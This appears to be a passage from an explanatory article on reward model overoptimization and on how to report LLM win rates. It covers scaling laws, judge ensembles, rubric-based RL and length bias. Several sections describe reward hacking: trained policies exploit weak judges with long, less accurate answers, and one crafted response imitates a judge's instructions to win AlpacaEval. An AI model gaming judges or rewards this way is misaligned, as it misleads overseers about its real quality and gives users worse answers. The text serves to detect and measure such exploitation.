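In the simple case above, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. Experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it can also fall. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against these smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which selects the response that the reward model scores highest out of $n$.

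The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. The best-of-$n$ formula peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and returns to zero when $d$ is 5. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$, so it is more credible than a curve fitted afterwards.

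Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward available at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

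Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, true reward can improve by at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward across responses, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further does not raise the bound, and it risks overoptimization. The logarithm also grows very slowly. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

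They tested this range with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted the peak gold rewards closely, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted existing responses, without training a policy or using human labels, so it is still unclear how well the law describes RLHF.

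Win rates show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with human-written answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well. A separate judge can therefore reveal overoptimization, but only if researchers measure the win rate at several points in training. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a final win rate of 65% is the highest of the run or has fallen from a peak of 75%.

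### Do more judges or more rewards help?

Averaging several judges' scores should cancel errors that the judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the benefit as the number of independent judges that would be equally reliable. For $J$ judges whose errors have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

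If the correlation between judges is 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise this above two. Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are right. If every judge overrates a response by one point, they give the same scores that accurate judges would give a response one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can distinguish these cases using the judges' scores alone, so somebody has to check the scores against outside evidence, such as human labels or verified answers.

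In one test, a model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and an ensemble of five reward models scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single reward model achieved on average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble still missed most of the problems for which a correct answer was available. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average, within the test's considerable uncertainty. The ensemble overrated its choices much less than single reward models did.

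Training against several judges can also fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several language models as judges made the reward curve smoother. But late in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as had happened with a single judge.

Likewise, using several rewards for different objectives protects against overoptimization only if the policy can't exploit them all in the same way. If most of the rewards correlate with verbosity, as they did in Wang and colleagues' reward model, the policy can raise most of them at once by writing more.

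### A separate judge can reveal exploitation

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training rewards on a task where each response can be checked exactly. Every run lasted 150 steps and started from a policy that scored 0.731 on the exact check. Training on the exact check raised that score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training on a deliberately weakened check lowered it to 0.667, even though the final policy scored 0.940 on the weakened check. Training on a language-model judge raised the exact score to 0.865, while the judge's scores for the policy reached 1.000 during training. An imperfect judge therefore does not always lead to exploitation, at least in a short run, but a high score from that judge can't show whether exploitation occurred.

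When no exact check exists, a stronger judge can substitute for one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between their scores widens, the policy may be exploiting the training judge. A judge that overrates every response by the same amount can't cause this widening, but a length bias can, because its effect grows as the policy's responses get longer.

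In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a win rate that depends on what the judge is asked. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each response against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results.

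With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

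The problem persisted with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained medical policy to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale, also given without the criteria, suggest a reason for the difference.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
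| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the criteria's weight was for including something in the response, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. A long response could therefore meet many criteria while making more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one run per setting and used no human judges for the overall comparison, so some of the preference for the starting model could reflect the panel's bias against long answers. Still, readers could not have seen the problem from either win rate alone.

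### How well do reward models judge?

Many studies have used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, known as HH-RLHF, to train and test reward models. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to relabel the data four times and removed pairs with inconsistent labels, toxic preferred responses, or empty or duplicate responses. They then measured how often existing reward models preferred the better response. The table gives some of the results as percentages. Guessing would score 50.

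| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Mixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 45.3 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| Beaver-7B | 61.8 | 25.4 | 46.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| Starling-34B | 77.3 | 80.5 | 80.2 |

GPT-J would tend to favour the more harmful model when judging harmlessness, because its accuracy is below 50%. Its ratings of a trained policy also matched human ratings poorly, while Starling-34B's matched them reasonably well. These accuracies measure agreement with GPT-4 as much as with people. Removing ambiguous pairs also makes the test easier than real judging.

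Liu and colleagues also trained policies with four of the reward models and found that the more accurate ones generally led to better results. Later benchmarks show a weaker relationship. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, tested whether benchmark scores predict the quality of models after RLHF. It found that among the best reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, were associated with worse results after training.

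The successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), reports a similar difficulty. Six reward models built from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark. The policies trained with them using PPO averaged between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tests, so a nearly nine-point difference between reward models made almost no difference to the policies' scores. Some reward models built from a different model than the policy, or trained on different prompts, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-$n$ sampling but did worse in PPO.

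This matters less for a judge than for a training reward. Judging a finished policy is closer to best-of-$n$ sampling than to PPO, because nothing trains against the judge afterwards. A reward model could be a poor choice for PPO and still be a useful judge if it works well on the kinds of responses it compares.

Huo and colleagues' benchmark, MRMBench, tests harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. Its harder version has three levels for each quality instead of two. On that version, the classifiers for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the highest average on the easier version, were right 87.3% of the time on harmlessness but only 51.5% on correctness. They report that MRMBench scores correlate strongly with results after PPO training, so testing each objective separately may be more useful than one overall ranking.

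### Length and style

A preference for longer responses is the best-known systematic error in language-model judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) proposed a correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline. As in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a statistical model estimates the win rate for responses of equal length, but this one also accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, from 0.94 to 0.98.

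Correcting the win rate for length can remove a real improvement if the extra length contains information that people want. It also doesn't account for other features that may sway a judge, such as headings, lists or a confident tone. Reporting both the raw and the corrected win rate shows how much the win rate depends on length.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length in the training objective changed the win rate achievable at a given KL divergence, but did not fix overoptimization and may even have made it worse. When a policy can no longer gain by writing more, training may lead it to exploit other errors.

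In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) submitted the same irrelevant response to every instruction in AlpacaEval and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The response imitated the structure of the instructions given to the language-model judge, so the judge misidentified what it was comparing.

This result proves that a model can achieve a high win rate without giving any useful answers, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary models. Zheng and colleagues designed the response to exploit the judge, and a policy trained on another reward is unlikely to produce anything like it. The danger is greater when the training reward comes from a language model with written instructions, because the policy might then learn a similar trick. Anyone who read a few of the winning responses would notice this trick immediately.

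### The case for win rates

The theoretical case for win rates is Zhang and Ranganath's proof that only some form of win rate respects both people's preferences and how often each prompt and response occurs. By contrast, a policy's accuracy at ranking the responses in a fixed dataset can improve while the policy becomes more likely to write bad responses that the dataset doesn't contain, so that people like its actual responses less. The DPO loss has the same problem, which is a reason to choose a checkpoint from a DPO run by win rate instead of loss.

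Zhang and Ranganath also tested methods that optimise win rates, including RLHF, on Pythia-2.8B. The same model supplied the preference labels and the final verdicts, so the judge could not make errors, but the trained policies' win rates over the starting model still ranged from 34% to 70%. Policies with a better training loss tended to have higher win rates, while no objective consistently did better than the others. A disappointing win rate may therefore result from poor optimisation, so it is sensible to run several seeds before concluding that the objective is at fault.

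The proof concerns only what one can conclude from preference data, and it takes the prompts, the baseline and the people who judge as given. It doesn't show that preferences capture everything a developer means by alignment.

Developers don't have to use the ordinary win rate. If $p$ is the probability that people prefer the new response, they could average $\log p$ instead, which heavily penalises responses that nearly everyone rejects. An evenly matched response would count −0.7, and one that 99% of people reject would count −4.6. But $p$ measures only how many people reject a response, not how much harm it could do. A clumsy answer and instructions for making a weapon could both lose 99% of comparisons and so get the same score.

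### What preferences leave out

Rare but severe harms barely affect a win rate. If one response in 1,000 contains dangerous instructions and loses its comparison, the win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval extends about three percentage points either side, which is too wide to detect the change. Counting harmful responses directly is better but still needs many prompts. If none of 1,000 responses is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful responses in a million.

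Factual errors affect a win rate only if the judge detects them. A fluent, detailed answer with a wrong dosage may beat a shorter correct one if the judge doesn't know the right dosage. When the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment rated factual correctness separately, it found a decline that the win rate based on the criteria didn't show.

An average win rate also hides disagreement between people. Suppose that 80% of users prefer the new model's responses 70% of the time, while the other 20% prefer them only 20% of the time. The overall win rate is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 60\%$. It would also be 60% if every user preferred the new model's responses 60% of the time. But in the first case, the new model is clearly worse for a fifth of users, who might share a language, a disability or a political view.

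Measuring how well a model fits individual preferences is harder still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks that rank reward models by how well they capture individual preferences, and checks each ranking against the results of PPO training. The rank correlation was 0.37 for the best benchmark and 0.14 and 0.03 for the other two. A reward model that ranks first on such a benchmark may therefore be little better than the others at producing a policy that suits individual users.

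A win rate measures behaviour only on the prompts in the test. Good answers to single questions are little evidence of how a model behaves late in a long conversation, when it uses tools, or when a user is trying to manipulate it. A separate set of prompts can reveal some of these problems. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy trained with the weak judge on HealthBench, an independent set of medical conversations. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain, although nothing in the training judge's reward had indicated that training should stop.

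### What makes a reported win rate informative

The judge should not have been used to train the models being compared, and people should check its verdicts on those models' responses. Suppose the win rate on 2,000 prompts is 62% according to the judge. On 300 of those prompts, the win rate is 61% according to the judge and 54% according to people. The judge overstates the win rate by seven points on these 300, so a reasonable estimate for all 2,000 is 55%. If the 300 prompts are a random sample, this correction also removes a length bias without anyone having to identify it.

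If a judge agrees with people on 77% of pairs and both models win about equally often, adding even an unlimited number of its verdicts to the human labels improves precision only as much as collecting 40% more human labels would. A cheap judge is most useful for comparing many versions of a model during development, but the final claim should rest on a reasonable number of human comparisons.

The report should give a separate result for each objective and show win rates with and without length control. If a policy's lead disappears at equal length, readers can decide whether the longer answers are worth having.

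Competing methods should also be compared at the same KL divergence, or preferably over a range of divergences. Otherwise, one method may win only because its developers stopped optimizing closer to the peak. Matching KL divergence is meaningful only between similar methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve similar gains.

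Evaluators should test safety directly and report absolute results, including both how often the policy gives harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them and how often it refuses harmless requests.
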